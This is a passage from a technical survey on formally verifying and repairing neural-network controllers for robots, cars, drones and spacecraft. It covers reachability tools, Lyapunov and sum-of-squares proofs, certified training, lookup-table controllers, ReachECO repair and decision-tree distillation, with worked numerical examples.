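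The comparison covered six tools on 12 instances from the competition. Four of the specifications are false in the straight-line version, so for these the tools only had to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER certified six of the eight true specifications and computed the reachable sets for all four false ones, completing ten instances in total. CORA completed eight, immrax seven, and the remaining tools four each. On the car model, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, OvertPoly 66 minutes, and OVERT four and a half hours. CORA, whose sets can tilt as the car turns, took 13 seconds.

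No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem in this test. CORA had proved the quadrotor property in the competition, so its failure shows again that a result for one version of a plant may not hold for another. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the best solvers can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics that autonomous machines require.

### Working from both ends

A verifier can shorten the chain of over-approximations by working from both ends. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) follows the loop forward from the starting states for most of the run and backward from the goal or the unsafe states for the last few steps.

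The closed loop x(k+1) = 0.2x(k) from the first section shows the idea. Every state between −1 and 1 should come within 0.01 of zero in three steps. Going backward, a state reaches this goal in one step if it is within 0.05 of zero, and in two steps if it is within 0.25. Going forward, one step takes all the starting states to within 0.2. Since 0.2 is less than 0.25, they all reach the goal in the remaining two steps, which completes the proof.

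The backward set for a goal must contain only states that certainly reach it, though it may leave some of them out. For unsafe states, the set must include every state that might reach them, even if it also includes some that can't. FABRIC finds the first kind of set by proposing a box, often from sampled states, and then checking with a forward analysis that the whole box reaches its target.

The researchers tested FABRIC on three plants with ReLU controllers of three widths. On the car model with 1,000 hidden units, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds for the goal and 409 for the unsafe states, a total of 794 seconds, which is about 3.7 times as fast. On the cart, forward analysis took about three seconds, and FABRIC only added computation. On the attitude problem with 64 units per layer, FABRIC took 10,808 seconds for both properties, compared with 5,823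 for forward analysis.

These tests also vary the width of the controller, with the plant and the number of layers fixed. On the attitude problem, quadrupling the width made little difference: forward analysis took 6,980 seconds with 32 units per layer, 5,823 with 64 and 7,223 with 128. On the car model, the analysis took two and a half times as long with 1,000 units as with 500. Each width has its own trained weights, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of size.

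### Stability over unlimited time

Proofs for unlimited time use a Lyapunov function V. The difficulty is then in finding V and proving that it always decreases, rather than in following the loop. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, point out that deciding stability is NP-hard in general even for a loop with a single neuron.

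One approach is to write the gain limits of 1990s robust control as quadratic constraints. For a tanh unit with input z and output y, the constraint is y(z − y) ≥ 0, which puts y between 0 and z. A computer then searches for a V that decreases for every combination of outputs the constraints allow. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. He Yin, Peter Seiler and Murat Arcak used this approach on controllers for a pendulum with two state variables and a car's steering with four. Both controllers had two hidden layers of 32 tanh units.

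Such a proof covers many networks besides the real one, so it may fail even when the real loop is stable. This happens with the two-unit controller u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The constraints put its first hidden output between 0 and x and its second between 0 and −x, so they allow both to be zero at once. The command would then be zero and the state of the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) would grow, so no V can satisfy the condition.

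Detailleur and colleagues use a more exact description. The output a of ReLU(x) is the only number that satisfies

a ≥ 0, a − x ≥ 0 and a(a − x) = 0

The last condition forces a to be either 0 or x, and the first two select the right one. For b = ReLU(−x), the conditions are b ≥ 0, b + x ≥ 0 and b(b + x) = 0. With these and V(x) = x², the decrease of V in one step can be written as

V(x) − V(1.2x − a + b) = 0.92x² + (0.2x + d)² + 2ab + 2(a − x)(b + x)

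where d = a − b − x. Squares are never negative, and neither are products of nonnegative factors, so every term is at least zero. The first is positive unless x is zero. V therefore decreases from every state, and the loop is stable everywhere, without any case splits or limits on the starting state. This is a sum-of-squares proof, and a semidefinite program can find the terms automatically.

The method requires a plant with polynomial equations. Polynomial conditions can describe ReLU exactly but not tanh, so Detailleur and colleagues propose substitutes for tanh that have a similar shape and that polynomials can describe. They also let V depend on the outputs of the hidden units, which makes its shape more flexible but adds variables. With four state variables, 300 hidden units and one command, the present and next steps together have 610 variables, and a table of all their pairwise products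 has more than 186,000 different entries.

In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real two-wheeled robot, 14 centimeters tall, that has to balance like an upright pendulum. Its state consists of its position, velocity, tilt and rate of tilt. The network imitates a model predictive controller that was too slow for the robot's small computer. They proved that the robot is stable near the upright position and found a region from which it is guaranteed to return there. No controller could bring it back from every state, because the motors accept at most 2 volts. In experiments, the network balanced the robot and followed a moving target better than a standard linear controller did.

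The proof still depends on a model of the robot that assumes the gears have no play and the wheels never slip, though the real gears do have play. The experiments are evidence that the controller performs well on the real robot, but they don't extend the proof to it.

Another option is to give the Lyapunov condition to an open-loop verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The controller, the plant and V form one graph, and the verifier checks that V decreases over a chosen region. Trajectories must not be able to leave this region, which is usually the set where V is below some level. V can be a neural network, and the plant doesn't have to be polynomial. In 2024, Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues used this approach for small controllers that they trained together with the Lyapunov functions. One of these controllers was for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables.

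The hardest parts of the region to verify are often its middle and its edge. Take the controller u = −tanh(x) for the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). It brings every state between about −5 and 5 to zero, while states outside that range grow in magnitude. At x = 4.9, the next state is 4.88, so the verifier's error must be less than 0.02 to prove that the state moves closer to zero. At x = 0.001, the next state is 0.0002, so the error must be less than 0.001. A verifier has to split the region into very small pieces near both the edge and the middle. Alternatively, it can stop short of the edge, which gives up some of the region, and use a separate argument close to the equilibrium.

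### Controllers that work from a camera

All the proofs so far assume that the controller receives the exact state. For a controller with a camera, a proof would also need a description of every image the camera might produce. Researchers replace this description either with a network that generates images or with a limit on the error in the estimated state.

Cai, Fan and Bak's analysis of the braking car, which used such a generator, left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided at 20 updates per second. Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on those cells and proved 1,116 of them safe, leaving 2,752 undecided. One of CLIPPER's tests doesn't require analyzing the network, because a car that is slow enough and far enough away for drag alone to stop it in time is safe whatever the controller does.

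The plant here has only two state variables and linear equations, but the experiments still took 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The generator also covers only a narrow range of scenes. It produces an image from the distance to the obstacle and four numbers, each between -0.01 and 0.01, that represent other changes in the scene. The proof doesn't apply to images the generator can't produce, such as one with unexpected glare.

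*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) leaves out the images. It assumes that the controller receives the true state plus an error of limited size, and that the error is always the worst possible one. The method places a grid over the states and works backward in time to compute, for each grid point, how close to failure the worst errors could bring the machine. If this value is positive, the machine stays safe when it starts from that state.

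Lin and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft that has to stay within 10 meters of a runway's center line while taxiing. A deep network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a short formula uses these estimates to compute the steering. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose limits that covered a given share of them. The aircraft was safe for 20 seconds from a start on the center line when the limits covered 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the worst errors could steer it off the runway, but changing the settings in the steering formula made it safe again.

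This result treats the deep network as a source of bounded errors, so the network's depth doesn't affect the computation, which took at most two seconds. But the error bounds come from test images. About three in a thousand of the measured errors fell outside them, and the share could be higher on a different runway or in different weather.

Lin and colleagues also verified a neural controller for a rover that has to avoid an obstacle. The controller has two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs, and its estimate of each position coordinate can be wrong by up to half a meter. They used α,β-CROWN to bound the command at every point of a million-state grid in 17 seconds, then computed the unsafe region in another 10. NNV needed about 15 minutes on ordinary processors, and the unsafe region it computed for a 2.5-second run was 3.2 times as large. Unlike the grid method, which uses no such sets, NNV had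 to wrap its sets in a box at every step.

A grid is practical only for plants with few state variables. The rover has three, so a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points. The quadrotor in the competition has 12, so the same resolution would require 10^24 points.

### Verified controllers and deployed ones

Some verified controllers are now about as large as those that fly racing drones. The verified cart controller with three hidden layers of 100 units has 20,801 parameters, and the controller for the racing drone Swift has 21,124. The quadrotor controller that CORA verified and the racing controller in MonoRace each have three hidden layers of 64 units and close to 10,000 parameters.

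But their tasks are very different. The simulated quadrotor starts level and has to rise to about one meter and stay there. It receives 50 commands in five seconds. MonoRace sends its motors 500 commands per second, so the same five seconds would take 2,500 steps, and two laps of the course about 8,000. A proof for a race would also have to cover fast turns and errors in the state the drone estimates from its camera.

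Controllers that work directly from images or text are also too large to verify today. The largest version of RT-2 has more than two million times as many parameters as the cart controller. Even a verifier fast enough for such a network would need equations describing the kitchen where the robot works and an exact definition of success for an instruction like "put the apple in the bowl".

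## Can a deep controller be made easier to verify?

The tools in the last section all verify a controller without changing it. A designer can also change the controller to make it easier to verify, sometimes much easier. This is why CORA took so much longer on one of the competition's two navigation controllers than on the other. The designers trained the slower-to-verify controller on individual states. They trained the other on small sets of states, with a penalty if a set produced a wide range of commands, which helps keep the reachable sets small.

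### Training on counterexamples

Ordinary training aims for good average performance, but a proof of stability fails if the Lyapunov function V rises from even one state. Many researchers therefore train the controller and V together, on the states where the proof fails. The method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Starting from random states, a gradient search looks for states from which V doesn't fall in one step of the closed loop.
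2. The program adds these counterexamples to a stored list.
3. It adjusts the weights of the controller and of V to remove the rise in V at the listed states.
4. It searches again with the new weights.

When several searches in a row find nothing, a verifier checks the condition for the whole region.

A simple example is the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = −w tanh(x) and, for simplicity, a fixed V(x) = x². V falls whenever the state moves closer to zero. The region runs from −4 to 4, and w starts at 0.5. The search finds the counterexample x = 4, where the next state is 4.3. If training on this state raises w to 2.4, the state 4 moves to 2.4, but the next search finds a counterexample near zero, because 0.1 now moves to −0.12. Training on both states might then lower w to 1.5, which works for the whole region. If the program had discarded the first counterexample, training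 could have lowered w so far that x = 4 failed again.

When the networks have thousands of weights, removing one counterexample can create many others. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that counterexamples accumulate and training fails unless the controller and V almost work at the start. They added a training stage before CEGIS, based on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, whereas earlier projects relied on carefully tuned starting controllers.

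In this first stage, the program trains V to approximate a function that adds up the state's distance from the goal along its whole future trajectory and maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The function is 0 at the goal and approaches 1 at the edge of the region from which trajectories converge, so the program can use the current V to estimate where that edge is and draw training states from both sides of it. Random sampling would rarely do this, since the region can be a small part of the training box. For a pole on a cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the box. The program also enlarges the box when trajectories leave it on their way to the goal.

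The regions certified this way had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. The proof leaves out a small neighborhood of the goal, where V isn't accurate enough. It therefore guarantees that trajectories enter this neighborhood and stay there, but not that they converge to the goal.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

A controller without counterexamples can still be slow to verify. For states between −1 and 1, these two networks both compute u = −x:

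u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1)

The two networks give the same command in every state, so a search for counterexamples can't distinguish between them. But the first network has two undecided units, and its linear bounds on the plant's next state were ±0.7 instead of the true ±0.2. The second network's only unit is always active, so its bounds are exact.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the bounds into the training loss. Backpropagation can compute how a linear bound changes with each weight, because the bound is calculated with ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication. The program divides the region into boxes and computes an upper bound on the violation of the Lyapunov condition in each box. It then adjusts the weights to lower every upper bound that is above zero. After each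 pass, it halves the boxes it still can't verify, cutting each in the direction that reduces the loss most.

The loss also includes counterexamples from a gradient search and a term that favors a large certified region. Without this term, training could satisfy the condition by making V so large that almost no state was in the region. α,β-CROWN then checks the trained controller, starting from the boxes that training produced.

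Shi and colleagues compared their method with CEGIS on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. When the controller received the full state, verification took 49 seconds with their method and 1.1 hours with CEGIS, and their certified region had 16 times the volume. When the controller received only sensor outputs and had to estimate the state, verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the volume was 164 times as large.

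When there are many state variables, a small difference in width produces a large volume ratio. With six state variables, a region with 16 times the volume is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues also gives a smaller speedup for this plant, a factor of 5.

### One command for each box of states

Rounding the controller's inputs can make it unnecessary to compute bounds on the network. Suppose the controller divides the range of each input into intervals, so that each combination of intervals forms a cell, and gives the same command for every state in a cell. A verifier can then find the command for a whole cell by running the network once. Only the plant's motion still needs bounds, so the depth of the network hardly matters. Bak and Tran's safety proof for ACAS Xu relied on rounding the inputs to a grid.

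Rounding makes control less precise. Suppose the controller for x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) divides the range from −1 to 1 into ten cells of width 0.2 and uses u = −c, where c is the center of the cell containing x(k). If the state differs from c by δ, the next state is 0.2c + 1.2δ. Ten runs of the controller, one per cell, are enough to prove that the next state is always between −0.3 and 0.3. After three steps the state stays within 0.1 of zero, but unlike with u = −x, it doesn't converge to zero.

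The designer can train a network with the cells already in place. Trainify (2022) starts with coarse cells and divides them during training until the controller meets its specification. BBReach (2024) fixes the cells before training and then follows boxes of states from cell to cell.

*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) also replaces the network's multiplications with lookup tables. The controller compares each input with 63 thresholds and records a 1 for each threshold the input reaches. Each table in the first layer takes six of these bits and stores a 0 or 1 for each of their 64 possible combinations. A second layer of tables processes the results in the same way, and the number of 1s in its output determines the command. Table entries have no slope, so training uses approximate gradients.

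Kresse and Lampert trained ten controllers of each kind for five simulated robots. The table gives the median total reward:

| Robot | Ordinary network | Weightless controller |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With 1,024 tables per layer, the weightless controllers matched the ordinary networks on every robot except HalfCheetah, which still learned to run, but more slowly. With 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input, HalfCheetah's reward rose above 10,300. But more thresholds also create more cells, which could make verification harder.

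### Repairing a controller that fails verification

If verification fails, retraining may remove the fault but cause new ones elsewhere, because each weight affects the controller's command in many states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which changes the command only in selected cells of the state space. The method works on controllers that give one command per cell, and the paper tests it on weightless neural networks.

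The faulty command may come several steps before the crash. Suppose a car is d meters from a wall and moves v meters per step. Braking lowers v by 1 after each move. The controller coasts at d = 6 and v = 3, which takes the car to d = 3. It then brakes, but the car reaches the wall at v = 2 and crashes on the next step. ReachECO would work backwards from there:

- At d = 0 and v = 2, every command leads to a crash.
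- At d = 3 and v = 3, braking leads to the state above, and coasting is worse.
- At d = 6 and v = 3, braking leads to d = 3 and v = 2, then to d = 1 and v = 1, and finally to a stop at the wall.

The repaired controller must therefore brake at d = 6 and again in the next two states. ReachECO applies this reasoning to boxes of states, and counts a command as safe only if every box it might lead to also has a safe continuation. It records the states from which no command can prevent a crash (the losing set) and treats them as unsafe from then on.

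Each successful search produces a constraint on the commands in certain cells. Two constraints may require different commands in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of commands that satisfies all the constraints and stays close to the original controller. If no such set exists, ReachECO looks for an earlier correction. It then repeats the forward analysis from the first step that the changes affect.

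Kresse and colleagues proved that the procedure always ends and that any controller it returns as repaired is safe for the stated period. It may also return "unknown". It will find a repair if one exists among the commands it searches, its over-approximations are tight enough to confirm the repair, and the solver doesn't run out of time.

They first repaired five cruise controllers that had collided in 12% to 33% of test runs. After the repair, all five were provably safe for unlimited time from about 96% of the states in which the car was closing in but could still avoid a collision. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because fewer runs incurred the 2,000-point penalty for a collision.

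When Kresse and colleagues gave ReachECO the losing set in advance, it took 2 seconds and changed the command in 8% of states. Retraining the same controllers on the failing states took 25 seconds and changed the command in 97%. Without the losing set, and with full braking as the only correction, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed the command in 13%. Another retraining method that didn't use the losing set never produced a controller that passed all the tests.

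ReachECO also verified three weightless controllers for the spacecraft docking task, which no tool in the 2026 competition had fully verified. It covered a larger set of starting states and took 15 to 65 minutes per controller. One controller needed no changes. Another had failed in 24% of test runs, and ReachECO fixed it by changing 3,309 of roughly 690 million cells. These controllers earned about as much reward as the competition's tanh network, but that network remains unverified.

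On a model of a car that steers around obstacles, 1,000 test runs had found no fault, but the forward analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, some of them in areas that the test runs almost never visited. The changes in those areas may have removed a rare fault or only compensated for loose bounds.

### Decision trees and smaller networks

A designer can also train a simpler controller, such as a decision tree, to imitate a deep one. The tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the pole's angle is above 2 degrees, and gives a fixed command at the end of each branch. Each branch covers a box of states, so the tree gives one command per box, as a regular grid does, but it has far fewer boxes if the task is simple.

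In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, which lets the tree control the plant during training and uses the deep network to label the states the tree reaches. States where a wrong command would do more harm count for more in training. The resulting trees performed as well as the original networks on three tasks. The researchers proved that one tree keeps a pole on a cart stable and that another never loses a simple version of the game Pong. Kresse and Lampert note that the method also works on HalfCheetah, at least for control.

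Decision trees are easy to read, but Christian Schilling, Anna Lukina and colleagues proved in 2023 that no algorithm can decide safety over unlimited time for every loop that contains one, even if the plant is extremely simple. The two-counter machine from the proof about neural networks shows why. The state is again the line number p and the counters c and d, and the plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). A tree can find the current line by comparing p with 0.5, 1.5 and so on, and can check whether a counter is zero. If line 3 adds 1 to c, the branch for that line gives the command (1, 1, 0). The feedback loop then runs the program without a neural network.

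The copy can also be another network. In 2019, Jiameng Fan, Chao Huang and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate the original while limiting how fast the copy's output could change with its input. A lower limit narrows the range of commands the copy can produce from a small box of states, and several tools computed tighter reachable sets as a result. If the limit is too low, however, the copy can't react as sharply as the original.

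A proof about a copy applies only to the copy, so the engineer has to deploy the tree or the smaller network in place of the original.

### Compressing a controller that is already verified

Correct-by-design methods begin with a controller that needs no later proof. A program divides the states into cells. For each cell and each command on a finite list, it computes every cell the plant might enter next. It then works backwards from the goal, marking a cell as winning if some command is certain to take the plant into cells already marked as winning without hitting an obstacle. It repeats this until it finds no new winning cells, and stores the suitable commands for each one in a table.

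These tables can be too large for the small computers inside machines. A plant with four state variables, each divided into 100 intervals, has 100 million cells. In *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) train a network to reproduce the table. They then run the network on every winning cell and check whether its command is among the suitable ones. Where it isn't, they store a suitable command in a short list of exceptions, which overrides the network when the machine runs.

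This last check restores the guarantee, because the network and the list together give a suitable command in every winning cell. The check can cover every case because the table is finite. But the running controller must round each state to its cell before using the network, since an unrounded state could produce a command that nobody has checked.

On the tasks that Majumdar and colleagues tested, the network and its exceptions used, on average, about 7,130 times less memory than the original table. The ACAS Xu networks have no list of exceptions, so nothing guarantees that they give the same advice as the table they compress.

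Other methods use the network earlier in the process. *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (van der Velden, 2020) describes COSYNNC, a program that alternates between training a network by reinforcement learning and verifying it on the cells. *NNSynth* (2021) uses a trained network to choose promising commands, then searches only for tables made up of those commands. If none of these tables meets the specification, the program turns the best one back into a network and trains it further.

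### Does a verifiable controller perform worse?

In these experiments, making controllers easier to verify mostly caused only a small loss in control performance. The main exception was HalfCheetah, where a larger controller performed better, which suggests that the smaller one had too little capacity.

But these results don't show that a controller can be both verifiable and good at a hard task. Kresse and Lampert measured rewards on robots such as Humanoid, which has 376 inputs, without proving anything about the closed loop. The controllers that ReachECO repaired had only two to four state variables. With 63 thresholds per input, Humanoid's input space has about 10^679 cells. A verifier only has to visit the cells the robot can reach, but with so many inputs, even a small box of states can overlap an enormous number of cells.

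Results from image classification are another reason for caution. Around 2023, the best networks with certified protection against small changes to every pixel classified only about half of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ordinary networks exceeded 95%. The drop in performance may be smaller in control, since a good controller usually gives similar commands in similar states anyway. Certified training has also produced larger certified regions than CEGIS, although a large region doesn't mean the controller is fast or saves energy.

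Some of the computation happens before the controller runs. Weightless controllers need so much computation during training that Kresse and Lampert consider training them feasible only in simulation. Majumdar and colleagues' method saves memory but also requires more computation in advance.

### Controllers that work from images

None of these experiments verified a controller that takes camera images as input. Rounding the pixel values still leaves too many possible inputs, because even a 64-by-64 image made only of black and white pixels can take 2^4096 forms. A decision tree that tests one pixel at a time is unlikely to recognize an obstacle under changing light. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong worked from a description of the game's state instead of the screen.

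The most practical way to make a deep controller easier to verify is to divide it, as Lin and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, and to train or repair only the part that computes the command. Shi and colleagues' drone controller is a step in this direction, because its proof covers errors in the estimated state. If the state were estimated from camera images, the limit on those errors would still depend on test images.

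Engineers can also leave the image-based controller as it is and add a shield, a separate program that replaces any command that could lead to an unsafe state. The proof then concerns the shield and the plant, so the size of the network doesn't matter. But the shield needs information about the state too. On a car, it might need the distance to the vehicle ahead to within a guaranteed margin. A radar could measure this distance without a neural network, but few sensors other than a camera can detect whether a traffic light is red.
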